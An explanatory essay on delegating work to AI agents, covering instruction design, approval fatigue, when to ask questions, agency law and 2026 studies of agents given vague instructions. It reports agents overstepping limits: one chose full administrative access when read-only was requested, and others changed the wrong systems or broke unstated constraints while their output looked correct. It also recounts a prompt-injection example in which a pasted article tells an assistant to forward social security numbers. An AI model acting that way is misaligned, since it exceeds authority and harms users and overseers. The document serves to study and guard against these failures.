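The best stopping conditions are events the agent can observe. To follow "Stop if the invoice is missing from the ledger", the agent only has to search the ledger. Holmström also lists low confidence, but this is less reliable because, according to Tomašev and colleagues, AI models tend to be overconfident even when they have the facts wrong.

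Holmström also separates authority (what the system may decide) from permissions (the technical access that makes it possible). A limit that exists only in the instruction depends on the agent reading and remembering it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked its coding agent, Claude, to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent instead chose a role with full administrative control. A separate program that checks the agent's actions blocked the attempt. The instruction had been clear, so more careful wording would probably not have helped.

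The same program has a stopping condition that needs no judgement by the agent. The program goes back to asking the user to approve actions if it blocks three in a row, or twenty in one session, and the agent can't make progress. Repeated blocks are a good sign that the agent's plan doesn't fit the limits.

### Changing the instruction during the work

The delegator may learn something after the work begins that changes how much it trusts the delegate. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's later account, a delegator who loses trust specifies more or takes decisions back, while one who gains trust can leave more open. The delegate can also have good reasons to seek a change, if it trusts itself more or less than the delegator does. An instruction should therefore state whether the delegate may reopen the terms, and how.

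The delegator can tighten an instruction in time only by noticing a problem and responding before the delegate does something irreversible. A manager who reads a report every evening can correct an assistant that moves one project a day, but will be too late to stop one that deletes a thousand files a minute. The delegator can ask for earlier warning or slow the work down, but the most reliable remedy is a pause just before the irreversible step.

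What the delegator sees matters as much as when they see it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. The practitioners largely understood agents through what they could directly observe and review, and were less clear about the agents' decisions and use of data. A useful progress report would therefore include what the assistant plans to do next, any change from the plan, and how much of each limit it has used, so that the manager doesn't have to work these out from a list of completed steps.

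Requiring a delegate to ask permission for every step gives less control than it seems to, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved 97 per cent of requests for single actions. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

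Anthropic used these results to justify a new default with fewer requests, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. But the decline within sessions is harder to explain this way, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness among developers who were otherwise careful. Of those who closely reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the danger apparently isn't enough to make developers look closely.

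People pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. A plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just be a way of improving it. Still, a manager with ten minutes will probably influence the work more by reading one plan than by approving a hundred steps.

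### How users loosen their control

Users tend to give agents more freedom as they gain experience, but they also interrupt them more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose with experience. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to the text of the study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

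These figures are consistent with people moving from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in, but they don't prove that experience causes the change. Users who kept going for hundreds of sessions may have been more trusting from the start. According to the study, the tool also required approval for each action by default, so some users may have been adjusting it to suit a preference they already had.

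Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Nearly half of active users had written rules to approve certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. Some of this is probably impatience rather than well-founded trust, since either could lead a user to change the same setting.

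Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Reliability was one answer, and in more than half of the responses developers asked for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Delegators can provide much of this themselves through the instruction and the permissions that go with it.

Software can also adjust the level of autonomy itself, as in *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026), which presents a coding agent that changes its own autonomy based on how the user interacts with it over many sessions. The work followed a survey of 21 engineers, whose preferences for oversight changed over time and who found existing settings frustrating. Automatic adjustment would save delegators effort, but the system has to distinguish trust from inattention, since counting every approval as trust would give the most freedom to agents whose users had stopped reading.

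A record of good results on the same kind of decision is a better reason to give the assistant more freedom. If it has moved twenty projects without a fault, the manager can stop reviewing moves, but has learned little about whether the assistant can tell which files matter. Jonny Holmström treats each increase in autonomy as a new decision that needs its own evidence, and would review the arrangement after an incident or a change of model. A change of model has no close equivalent with human staff, who don't change so suddenly.

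### The storage instruction, finished

The manager started with "cut the storage bill". In the version below, Dana is a colleague in the IT department.

| Instruction | Reason |
|---|---|
| "We need lower running costs for next year's budget, so a lasting saving matters more than a quick one." | The purpose helps the assistant with choices that no other line covers, such as whether a cheaper contract that starts next year is worth suggesting. |
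| "Get the monthly bill from $10,000 to $8,000 or less by the March invoice, then stop." | Only the manager knows the budget, and anyone can check the invoice. Without "then stop", the assistant might go on to riskier savings that nobody needs. |
| "Compress files, move them to cheaper storage, or use any other method we could reverse within a month." | The assistant knows more about usage and prices. The manager can't list every good method but can describe what makes one acceptable. |
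| "Work only on projects marked as finished in the project register." | The manager approved a similar step for finished projects last quarter. The register spares the assistant from judging which projects are finished. |
| "Keep the contents of every file intact, and leave the auditors' folders alone." | A loss could be permanent, the assistant may not know what the auditors need, and the line takes seconds to write. |
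| "Nobody should have to wait more than four hours for a file." | Delays for other teams don't appear on the invoice, so the target alone gives the assistant no reason to avoid them. |
| "Spend at most $500 on one-off fees. Don't change our contract or give an outside firm access to our files." | The company has to live with a contract, and can't take back what an outsider has read. A small budget saves the assistant from asking about minor fees. |
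| "Send me a one-page plan, and start with one small project if I haven't objected within two working days." | The manager is more likely to read a plan than a stream of requests. Silence is enough here because the assistant can reverse the first step. |
| "Keep the originals. Dana will open a sample of the new copies and then delete the originals herself. Wait for her check before you start on the other projects." | Deleting the originals is the one irreversible step, so a person takes it, after a check that doesn't depend on the assistant. |
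| "Stop and write to me if a copy won't open, if a finished project turns out to be in use, or if you can't reach $8,000 within these limits. The limits come before the target." | The assistant can observe each of these events. The last sentence settles the conflict that is most likely to arise. |

The manager has left open the order of the projects, the type of storage, the tools and the exact start date. Specifying these would take time, and the other lines already cover any loss it would prevent. Keeping two copies for a few days will raise the bill slightly at first, but being able to go back is worth the extra money.

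Permissions can enforce several of the lines. The assistant's account should be able to read and copy the finished projects but not delete anything, and it should have no access to the auditors' folders or the contract. The four-hour limit and the choice of a reversible method still depend on the assistant's judgement, so the manager should read those parts of the plan most carefully.

If the first few projects go well, the manager could stop asking for a plan for similar ones and let Dana check fewer files. Projects still in use would need a new instruction, because the assistant would have to judge which files people rely on, and its work on finished projects would have provided little evidence that it can.

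## How a delegate should fill the gaps

Even a carefully written instruction leaves gaps. While following the finished storage instruction, the assistant might open a completed project and find a client's files. The manager said nothing about clients' files and may not know they are there. A delegate told only to "cut the storage bill" will face many more gaps. At each one, the delegate can infer the answer from context, choose an answer and state the assumption, do the reversible part first, ask, or stop.

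### The delegate's options

Inferring the answer takes none of the delegator's time, so it usually makes sense to try this first. The assistant can read the client's contract, check who last opened the files and look at what the manager approved last quarter. Asking wastes the manager's attention if any of these would have settled the matter. The danger is that the delegate wrongly assumes this manager wants what most managers want.

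When the delegate has little evidence but a mistake would do little harm, it can choose an answer and state it. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. A user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists what it plans to assume, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. Correcting a list takes the user less effort than answering a series of open questions. Stating an assumption only in the final report is less useful, because by then the user may have to pay to change a booking.

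Doing the reversible part first makes a mistake easier to undo, though no less likely. Instead of deleting a folder, the assistant can move it to the provider's thirty-day bin. A reversible step can also produce evidence. If the assistant makes a folder read-only for a week, any program that still tries to write to it will report an error.

Asking is best when only the delegator knows the answer, such as how much inconvenience the manager will accept. Asking also lets the delegate get permission, which inference can't provide.

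Stopping makes sense when nobody can answer the delegate's questions, or when every available action might break a limit. But stopping also has drawbacks, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's model Claude not to treat being unhelpful as automatically safe. Stopping halfway can be worse than never starting, for example if half of a project's files have moved and its links no longer work. A delegate should therefore look for gaps in its instructions before it begins, and stop only the work they affect.

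### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the delegate's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L, and a question that settles the matter costs c, mostly in the delegator's time. Guessing has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, while asking costs c whatever the answer turns out to be. The delegate should ask rather than guess when

(1 − p)L > c.

Say the assistant has found two old folders and is 80 per cent sure, in each case, that nobody needs them. Asking the manager costs $5 of the manager's time. Restoring the first folder would cost $20, so deleting it has an expected loss of 0.2 × $20 = $4. That is less than the cost of asking, so the assistant should delete it. Restoring the second would cost $20,000 because people would have to redo the work in it, so the expected loss is $4,000 and the assistant should ask. The assistant is equally sure about both folders, so it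 can't decide when to ask from its confidence alone.

The assistant could also leave a folder where it is. If deleting the folder saves G when the guess is right, the expected gain is

- pG − (1 − p)L from deleting it without asking
- pG − c from asking first
- zero from leaving it alone.

| Saving if nobody needs the folder | Loss if somebody does | Delete without asking | Ask first | Best choice |
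|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | $28 | $27 | Delete |
| $40 | $20,000 | −$3,968 | $27 | Ask |
| $5 | $20,000 | −$3,996 | −$1 | Leave it alone |

A question therefore has to pass a second test, pG > c. Deleting the folder in the last row is dangerous, but it would save so little that the folder isn't worth anyone's attention. In the second row, asking gains the company $27 rather than thousands, because the assistant could have avoided the danger by doing nothing.

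Using the bin changes L. If anyone who needed the $20,000 folder were certain to notice within thirty days, and moving it back cost $20, the assistant could go ahead without asking. But if there is a one in ten chance that nobody notices until the bin has emptied, the expected loss is 0.2 × (0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $20,000), or about $404, and the assistant should still ask.

### Vague answers, several gaps and overconfidence

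The rule assumes that the answer will resolve the delegate's uncertainty. If it does so only with probability r, and a vague answer tells the delegate nothing new, the question is worth asking when r(1 − p)L > c. For a folder that costs $40 to restore, the expected loss from guessing is $8. A question with a 50 per cent chance of a useful answer is therefore worth $4, which is less than the cost of asking. If better wording raises that chance to 90 per cent, the question is worth $7.20.

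A vague answer is more dangerous when the manager may not know what could be lost. A manager who replies "do whatever you think best" may be letting the assistant decide, or may not know that the folder contains $20,000 of work. The assistant can prevent this misunderstanding by mentioning the value of the work in the question.

Several small gaps can together justify a question that none would justify alone. Three folders like the first have a combined expected loss of $12. Most of the cost of a question comes from interrupting the manager, so one message about all three might cost $7 and be worth sending. If the assistant is already writing to the manager about the expensive folder, it should add a line about a cheap one if that line costs less than $4.

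The assistant should first ask what the saving is for, because the answer may make other questions unnecessary. If the saving is for next year's budget, the assistant also learns something about how soon it has to appear and whether one-off fees are acceptable.

A delegate can use several of its options in one message. An assistant told only to cut the storage bill might write: "I'll start tomorrow by compressing finished projects, which I can undo. I'm assuming that saving about a fifth is enough. Which records do the auditors need, and may I delete anything for good? I won't touch those records or delete anything until you reply."

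Another difficulty is that the delegate has to estimate p. The rule can be rearranged to say that the delegate should ask unless p is at least 1 − c/L, so the estimate only has to be accurate enough to place p above or below that threshold. If a question costs $5, the threshold is 75 per cent for the $20 folder and 99.975 per cent, or one mistake in 4,000, for the $20,000 folder. An assistant that can't tell whether it is 80 or 95 per cent sure should therefore ask about the $20,000 folder either way. Misjudging p does more harm between these extremes, as with a $200 folder, where the threshold is 97.5 per cent. An assistant that believes it is 98 per cent sure, but is right only 80 per cent of the time, will accept an expected loss of $40 to save a $5 question.

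This kind of error seems common. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compared how confident OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was in its actions with how often it succeeded. The model was overconfident on all five sets of tasks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the tasks and the prompt. The model dates from 2025, and confidence in an action isn't the same as confidence in having understood a request. Still, a delegate would do better to estimate its chance of being right from its record than from how certain it feels. If eight of its last ten guesses about unused folders were right, it should put the chance that its next guess is right at 80%, even when it feels certain.

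### The test in agency law

Lawyers have a different test for when a delegate may act without asking. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a delegate has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the delegator wants it to do so, and that belief is in accordance with what the delegator has said or done. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* reduces section 2.01 to these two conditions. Section 2.02 extends actual authority to the implied, necessary and incidental acts mentioned earlier.

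Open Casebook uses a brake repair to illustrate what a delegate may do without separate permission. A mechanic can surely use a half-inch socket but can't open a laboratory to develop new braking technology at the customer's expense. Ordering the parts that the repair needs falls between these cases, and would normally count as necessary.

The second question matters most in the storage example. The assistant may have good reason to think a three-year contract would be a bargain. But it has no authority to sign if it believes the manager wants to sign only because of its own view of the price, and not because of anything the manager has said or done.

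A delegate's incidental acts can have large consequences. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over whether homeowners were bound by contract terms printed on packages of shingles that their roofers had ordered and opened. An AI assistant that clicks "I agree" to install a compression program raises much the same problem.

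An AI assistant doesn't fit the legal definition of an agent well. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act for the principal. Current AI systems aren't legal persons, so the test is only an analogy here, and who pays for harm is a separate matter.

The requirement to rely on the delegator's words or conduct works well as an analogy, because software can record what an assistant read before it acted. The program that She and colleagues built makes a similar check by tracing each proposed action back to the user's request and other context. In one example, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent tries to send Daniel the money instead. On one set of test cases, a language model judging actions without this framework had an error rate of 44.3 per cent on misaligned actions, and the program reduced it to 2.1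 per cent. On another set, the rate fell only from 32.4 to 18.7 per cent, so tracing is not reliable everywhere.

The same requirement helps the delegate handle text written by somebody else. In another example in the Model Spec, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The user never expressed that wish, so the instruction has no authority even though it appears in the user's message. OpenAI wants the assistant to write the summary, point out the instruction and leave the emails alone.

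The standard of what is "reasonable" is harder to apply to an AI assistant, which may know more about storage than anyone in the company but less about the company than its newest employee. Perhaps the fairest comparison is with a competent newcomer who has read the same documents, since that doesn't assume the assistant has office knowledge it never had.

The legal test also leaves out the size of the possible loss. An 80 per cent belief that the manager wants a folder deleted could well be reasonable, so the assistant might have authority to delete it even though it would be foolish not to ask. A sensible delegate therefore uses both tests. It asks or stops if it lacks authority, however favourable the numbers are, and if it has authority, it still works out whether a question is worth asking.

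Outsiders may also misjudge how much authority a delegate has. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024), the delegator can be bound when their words or actions lead a third party to reasonably believe that the delegate has authority. If the manager tells the storage provider that the assistant handles the account, the provider may believe that the assistant can change the contract. A private instruction to the assistant won't correct that belief, so the assistant should tell the provider that any change needs the manager's approval.

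### Developers' rules for AI assistants

OpenAI added rules for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* list no changes to them through August 2026. An assistant with a long task should have an agreed scope, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the money, time and data it may use, and when it has to pause. It must stay within the scope even if going further seems to serve the user's interest, but it can ask for a wider one. Each scope has a time limit, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope.

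Within the scope, the assistant should keep side effects small. OpenAI prefers steps the assistant can reverse itself to steps the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, the assistant should consider making a backup or trying a dry run. If it still can't tell what the user prefers, it should choose something acceptable in every plausible case. For example, compressing finished projects suits both a manager who is short of cash this month and one who is planning next year's budget.

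One of the examples shows how hard such rules are to apply. A user asks the assistant to cancel newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails from the last six months. In OpenAI's preferred response, the assistant offers to show a list before it cancels anything, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The list is sensible because the assistant has to guess which newsletters the user reads. The offer to archive is harder to justify, since the user plainly asked for deletion and old advertisements are seldom worth keeping. The best argument for it is that the assistant might mistake a receipt for an advertisement.

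Askell and colleagues put more weight on interpretation. They say Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. It should avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

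This reflects a general preference at Anthropic for judgement over strict rules. Askell and colleagues accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate, but argue that rules often don't cover the situations that arise. OpenAI's scope is easier to enforce, because a harness can block a payment above the limit but can't easily detect when an assistant has interpreted its instructions too liberally. But a written scope also has gaps, and the assistant can fill them only by interpreting the scope.

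Both companies largely let the model decide when to ask. OpenAI's models should ask "as appropriate", and Claude should ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". OpenAI's instruction that an agent should minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding is closer to the rule for asking, because it takes account of L. "Genuine ambiguity" is mainly about p, so a model that went by it alone would treat the $20 folder and the $20,000 folder alike. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

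### Teaching models when and what to ask

Telling a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. The main test in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) used 1,952 questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. It scored answers from 0 to 1 by how far their wording overlapped with the correct answers. A small model scored 0.31 when it always answered directly and 0.18 when it always asked for clarification first. When the prompt let it choose, it scored 0.48, but it asked for clarification on 41 per cent of the clear questions and only 33 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

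Always asking may have scored low because the model asked bad questions, so the score doesn't prove that asking does harm. In one case, a user wanted the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. When a model asked for "more context", the user just reworded the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. Asking which period the user meant led to the right answer.

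Li and colleagues trained the model with a separate reward for each skill. To teach it what to ask, they measured how much the user's reply helped a fixed copy of the model to predict the correct answer:

log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

They call this counterfactual information gain. A reply that only repeats the request scores about zero. To teach the model when to ask, they added 0.3 to its reward when it asked about an ambiguous question and subtracted 0.3 when it didn't ask about one or asked about a clear one.

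The trained model scored 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the same training without the two rewards. It asked for clarification on 87 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 26 per cent of the clear ones. Without the reward for when to ask, it did so on only 17 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Without the reward for what to ask, it still asked often, but its answers afterwards were less accurate. The two skills therefore seem to need separate teaching.

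The trained model still asks for clarification too often. It does so for about a quarter of the clear questions in this dataset, and since only about 16 per cent of the questions are ambiguous, roughly six in ten of its requests are unnecessary. That matters little with a simulated user who always replies helpfully, but it would annoy a real one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to agents that use tools. A small separate model monitored an agent handling simulated retail and airline requests, and could question the user after each step. Its reward for asking was the increase in the probability it assigned to the user's true goal, and its reward for staying silent was zero. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so that the model couldn't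 earn rewards by asking vague ones.

Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate. The 3.7-point gain amounts to only a few more successes per agent over 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It may be small partly because missing information caused few of the failures. One agent succeeded only 18 per cent of the time even when it received the full request from the start, compared with 15.4 per cent when it had the vague request and no questions.

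Matsnev's method needed no training. Before each action, the model reported one number for its confidence in the action and another for how much the request left unspecified. If the second number was high, the agent asked the user a question. Keeping the two numbers separate is useful because an agent can be unsure when a task is hard or when the request is unclear, but asking the user helps only when the request is unclear.

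Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of them. The agents identified the incomplete requests better than agents that reported a single confidence score, but the results varied widely. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten of the incomplete requests, while GLM-4.7 asked about eight in ten. Average success across these and three unmodified sets of tasks fell from 28.6 to 27.0 per cent. Matsnev suggests that assessing the request took effort away from doing the task.

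GPT-5.1 may not have been wrong to ask so rarely. Matsnev's scoring counts every removed detail as a gap, but a request for a shirt can be complete without a colour. Some of the office tasks that Pu and colleagues shortened were also still complete.

None of these methods accounts for how much a mistake would matter. Suppose the manager is equally likely to prefer either of two equally good compression formats. In information theory, the delegate's uncertainty about the format is one bit. Its uncertainty about whether somebody needs the $20,000 folder is only 0.72 bits when p is 0.8. A delegate that always asked the most informative question would therefore ask about the format. To choose the right question, it would also need to estimate the loss from guessing wrong.

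### The case against asking more

Asking can fail even when each question looks reasonable. When Deng and colleagues varied the number of questions allowed per task, the agent's success rate rose from about 15 per cent to more than 21 per cent at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that the extra conversation distracted the agent. Questions also interrupt people, and an assistant that works overnight may lose hours waiting for a reply.

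The more serious objection is that frequent questions make people careless. OpenAI warns that requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the number of requests grew. A delegate deciding whether to ask a question should therefore also consider how much less carefully people will answer later ones.

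For example, suppose a manager answers nine in ten questions carefully when there are five a week, but only six in ten when there are fifty. If a careless answer to one of the original five would lose $4,000 of work, the drop in attention costs an expected $1,200. If the 45 extra questions each prevent an expected loss of $4, they save only $180 in total. An assistant that judged each question separately could miss this, because the extra questions do their damage by making the manager less careful with the important one.

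A delegate can ask fewer and better questions. It can collect minor points for one message, continue with reversible work while it waits, and interrupt the manager only when a large loss is at stake. It can also ask for information instead of approval, because a manager can click "yes" without reading the request but has to read "Which records do the auditors need?" to answer it. A tired manager may still answer badly.

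Even a good delegate sometimes has to ask, though one could also object that the delegator chose open delegation to avoid making every decision. That objection holds for licences and for gaps the delegate can close from the evidence. But even a brilliant assistant can't infer from the access logs that the auditors telephoned the manager this morning. More capable delegates should need to ask fewer questions about method, but they will still depend on the delegator for facts and preferences that nobody has written down.

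## What AI assistants do with underspecified instructions

A delegate should ask before acting if a wrong guess would have serious consequences and only the delegator knows the answer. Researchers test whether AI agents do this by giving them the same task many times and changing only how complete the instruction is. In most of the experiments published in 2026, agents went ahead more often than they asked. The resulting problems depended on which part of the instruction was incomplete.

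### Guessing the target

Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of their 69 tasks, or 2,208 in all, by combining four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about its target and two levels of possible damage. The versions that were clearest about the target gave its full name, and the vaguest used a phrase such as "the old one" that could refer to several things. The more dangerous versions placed the operation on a shared live system. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same across all versions of a task.

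They tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. The agents could run any command without approval. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state. A run counted as a safe success if the agent had done what the user intended, touched nothing else and used no broader command than the task needed.

Agents became only a little more cautious when the target was unclear, acting in 70.9 per cent of runs when the instruction named the target and 59.5 per cent when it was vaguest. But among the runs in which they acted, safe successes fell from 67.9 to 8.6 per cent, and the share in which they changed the wrong thing rose from 9.6 to 75.1 per cent. Safe successes therefore fell from about 48 to about 5 per cent of all runs.

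Unclear wording about the action did less harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that succeeded safely fell from 50.9 per cent at the clearest level to 29.4 per cent at the vaguest. If only one folder fits the description, an agent can often work out what the user wants done with it.

Agents acted about as often when the possible damage was high (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it was low (65.5 per cent). A sensible delegate needs to be far surer before it risks a $20,000 folder than a $20 one, but these agents seem to have gone ahead with about the same confidence either way. However, the experiment had only two levels of damage, so the contrast may have been too weak to change much.

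The paper's abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs crossed at least one boundary, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the five combinations of model and harness overstepped in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness both overstepped in about 56 per cent of the runs in which they acted. But DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83 per cent of runs and Haiku in only 48 per cent, so over all runs DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in 46.3 per cent and Haiku in 27.0 per cent. Someone deciding whether to send a vague instruction needs the figure for all runs, because the agent may not act on it. The higher figure applies once the agent has acted.

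Agents were also more likely to exceed the necessary scope when a task involved shared controls, such as the routing of web traffic or the rules for keeping logs. They did so in 60 and 77 per cent of runs on these tasks, compared with 14 to 38 per cent when the task concerned a single object, such as an old branch of a program's code. A rule for keeping logs may cover every project, so an agent that changes it to tidy up one project can easily affect all the others.

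### Why agents ask about some gaps and not others

In Ji and colleagues' experiment, agents asked more questions as the target became less clear. The effect was less regular when the wording about the action became less clear. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30 per cent of runs at the clearest level and 63 per cent at the third level, but only 50 per cent at the vaguest. The possible damage had little effect on how often it asked.

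Their explanation is that an agent can easily put its question into words when the target is missing. An agent told to delete "the old one" can list the folders, see four old ones and ask which the user means. When the whole intention is vague, the agent has no such list of alternatives. An agent warned that the system is live learns that a mistake would be serious, but the warning doesn't identify any missing fact.

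Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with other kinds of gap. Agents asked in 31.8 per cent of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6 per cent when context was missing and 4.9 per cent when constraints were. An agent given a file but no goal soon gets stuck, whereas one that doesn't know a file is off limits can finish the work without finding out, so it has no reason to stop.

Assistants asked many questions in this test when the goal was missing, but in the other experiment they asked fewer questions about the vaguest instructions than about slightly clearer ones. This is probably because Huang and colleagues removed the goal entirely, while even the vaguest instructions in the other experiment suggested something to do. An agent that can see a plausible next step tends to take it. "Cut the storage bill" suggests many next steps, so an assistant could work for days without needing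 to know about the auditors.

### Finished work that breaks the rules

Huang and colleagues tested each of 48 tasks with one complete instruction and six incomplete ones. They ran every version three times on each of 20 combinations of model and harness, or 20,160 runs in total. They recorded separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it kept to the constraints in the complete instruction, even when it hadn't seen them. Each row below for an incomplete instruction averages the results from two versions, one with ambiguous information and one with missing information.

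| Instruction | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Unclear goal | 19.8% | 93.4% | 18.7% |
| Unclear context | 25.7% | 91.8% | 23.6% |
| Unclear constraints | 74.9% | 25.7% | 16.8% |

An unclear goal reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing altogether, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the complete instruction, but none of the 2,880 runs both completed the task and complied with the constraints.

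The low completion rate for unclear goals understates how well the agents did. Nobody answered their questions during the runs, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted counted as not completing the task. This explains only part of the fall, since agents asked in fewer than a third of runs even when the goal was missing.

Unclear context mainly led agents to waste effort. They processed about 174,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, compared with 107,000 when the instruction was complete. They may have used many of the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources. Even so, their success rate was far below its level with complete instructions.

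A delegator who looked only at the finished work would notice an unclear goal at once but might never notice a broken constraint. In one task, which was to write a report from a website's access logs, DeepSeek's larger V4 model produced twelve byte-identical reports across two harnesses and two versions of the instruction. Yet in five of those runs the agent had broken the access rules, in at least one case by opening a file that contained secret material. The storage manager faces the same problem, because an invoice for $8,000 looks the same whether or not the assistant read the auditors' folders along the way.

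When the constraints were unclear, 77.5 per cent of completed runs had violated them, compared with 5.6 per cent when the goal was unclear. Completing the task was therefore poor evidence of compliance. Only a record of what the agent opened and changed would have shown whether it had complied.

### Is it fair to judge agents by limits nobody stated?

An agent can't obey a rule it has never seen, so one could argue that these tests penalize agents for their users' mistakes. The objection is strong against the versions of Huang and colleagues' tasks with missing constraints. In the earlier meeting-scheduling task, the wording seemed to invite the agent to open the protected files, and the tool descriptions also changed. With the complete instruction, one tool's description included a warning that it opened private information the agent didn't need, but with the constraint missing, the description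 just called this information the readiness profile for the task. Under the test from agency law, an assistant would have had good grounds to think it was allowed to open the information.

The figure of zero successes is therefore weak evidence that agents are careless. But it still helps predict what happens when a delegator forgets to state a limit, whoever is at fault for the breach. The versions with ambiguous constraints are a somewhat fairer test of the agents. The scheduling instruction, for example, still prohibited retrieving material that was clearly secret. Even so, agents kept to the intended constraints in fewer than half of the runs with ambiguous constraints. The tool descriptions, which presented the protected files as part of the normal submission process, may have misled them here too.

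A better reply to the objection is to test agents only on requirements they could have discovered. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 64 software and research tasks. In its main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a program that retries the payment. The shop's records show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so an agent that just adds the retry will charge customers twice. The user hasn't noticed this, so asking them wouldn't reveal it, but the agent can find it by reading the records.

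Each task had five requirements, and the incomplete instruction covered at most two of them. Human reviewers checked that an agent could infer the others from the project's files or by running its programs. The eight strongest models met every requirement in 61 to 83 per cent of tasks when the instruction listed all five. With the incomplete instruction, their success rates on the first attempt were 53 to 67 percentage points lower. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64.1 to 10.9 per cent.

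Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed runs by strong and weak models, and found that the agent had mishandled the available evidence in 72 of them, which makes those failures hard to blame on the user. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it. In another 25, the agent made up a rule in place of one that the project documented.

When agents' general instructions told them to treat the user's request as evidence of what the user needed, they met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt than agents told to follow the request literally. The agent still has to find out what the delegator would want on each open point, rather than assume it is free to choose, but it looks for the answer in the project before asking the delegator.

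This only partly answers the objection. A requirement can be discoverable but so well hidden that a competent newcomer would miss it too, and an agent can't search every file for requirements that may not exist. The test also has a right answer for each requirement, whereas real instructions also contain licences, which leave a choice to the agent. An agent that kept looking for a hidden requirement in those cases would waste its time.

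Incomplete instructions are common outside the laboratory. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents, and in 56 of them the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have found about half of the useful requirements that users added later by investigating the project. Only the user could supply the rest, so an agent needs to be good at both investigating and asking.

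### What an answer is worth

Since nobody answered the agents' questions in their experiment, Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. For each run they calculated

(1 − C)J + CF,

where J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, and F is how often the same model and harness succeeded at the same task with the complete instruction. An agent that asked therefore gets the result it would have had with full information, and an agent that didn't ask keeps its own result.

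By this estimate, answering the agents' questions would raise their success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal is missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when constraints are missing. The second gain is small because agents rarely asked about constraints.

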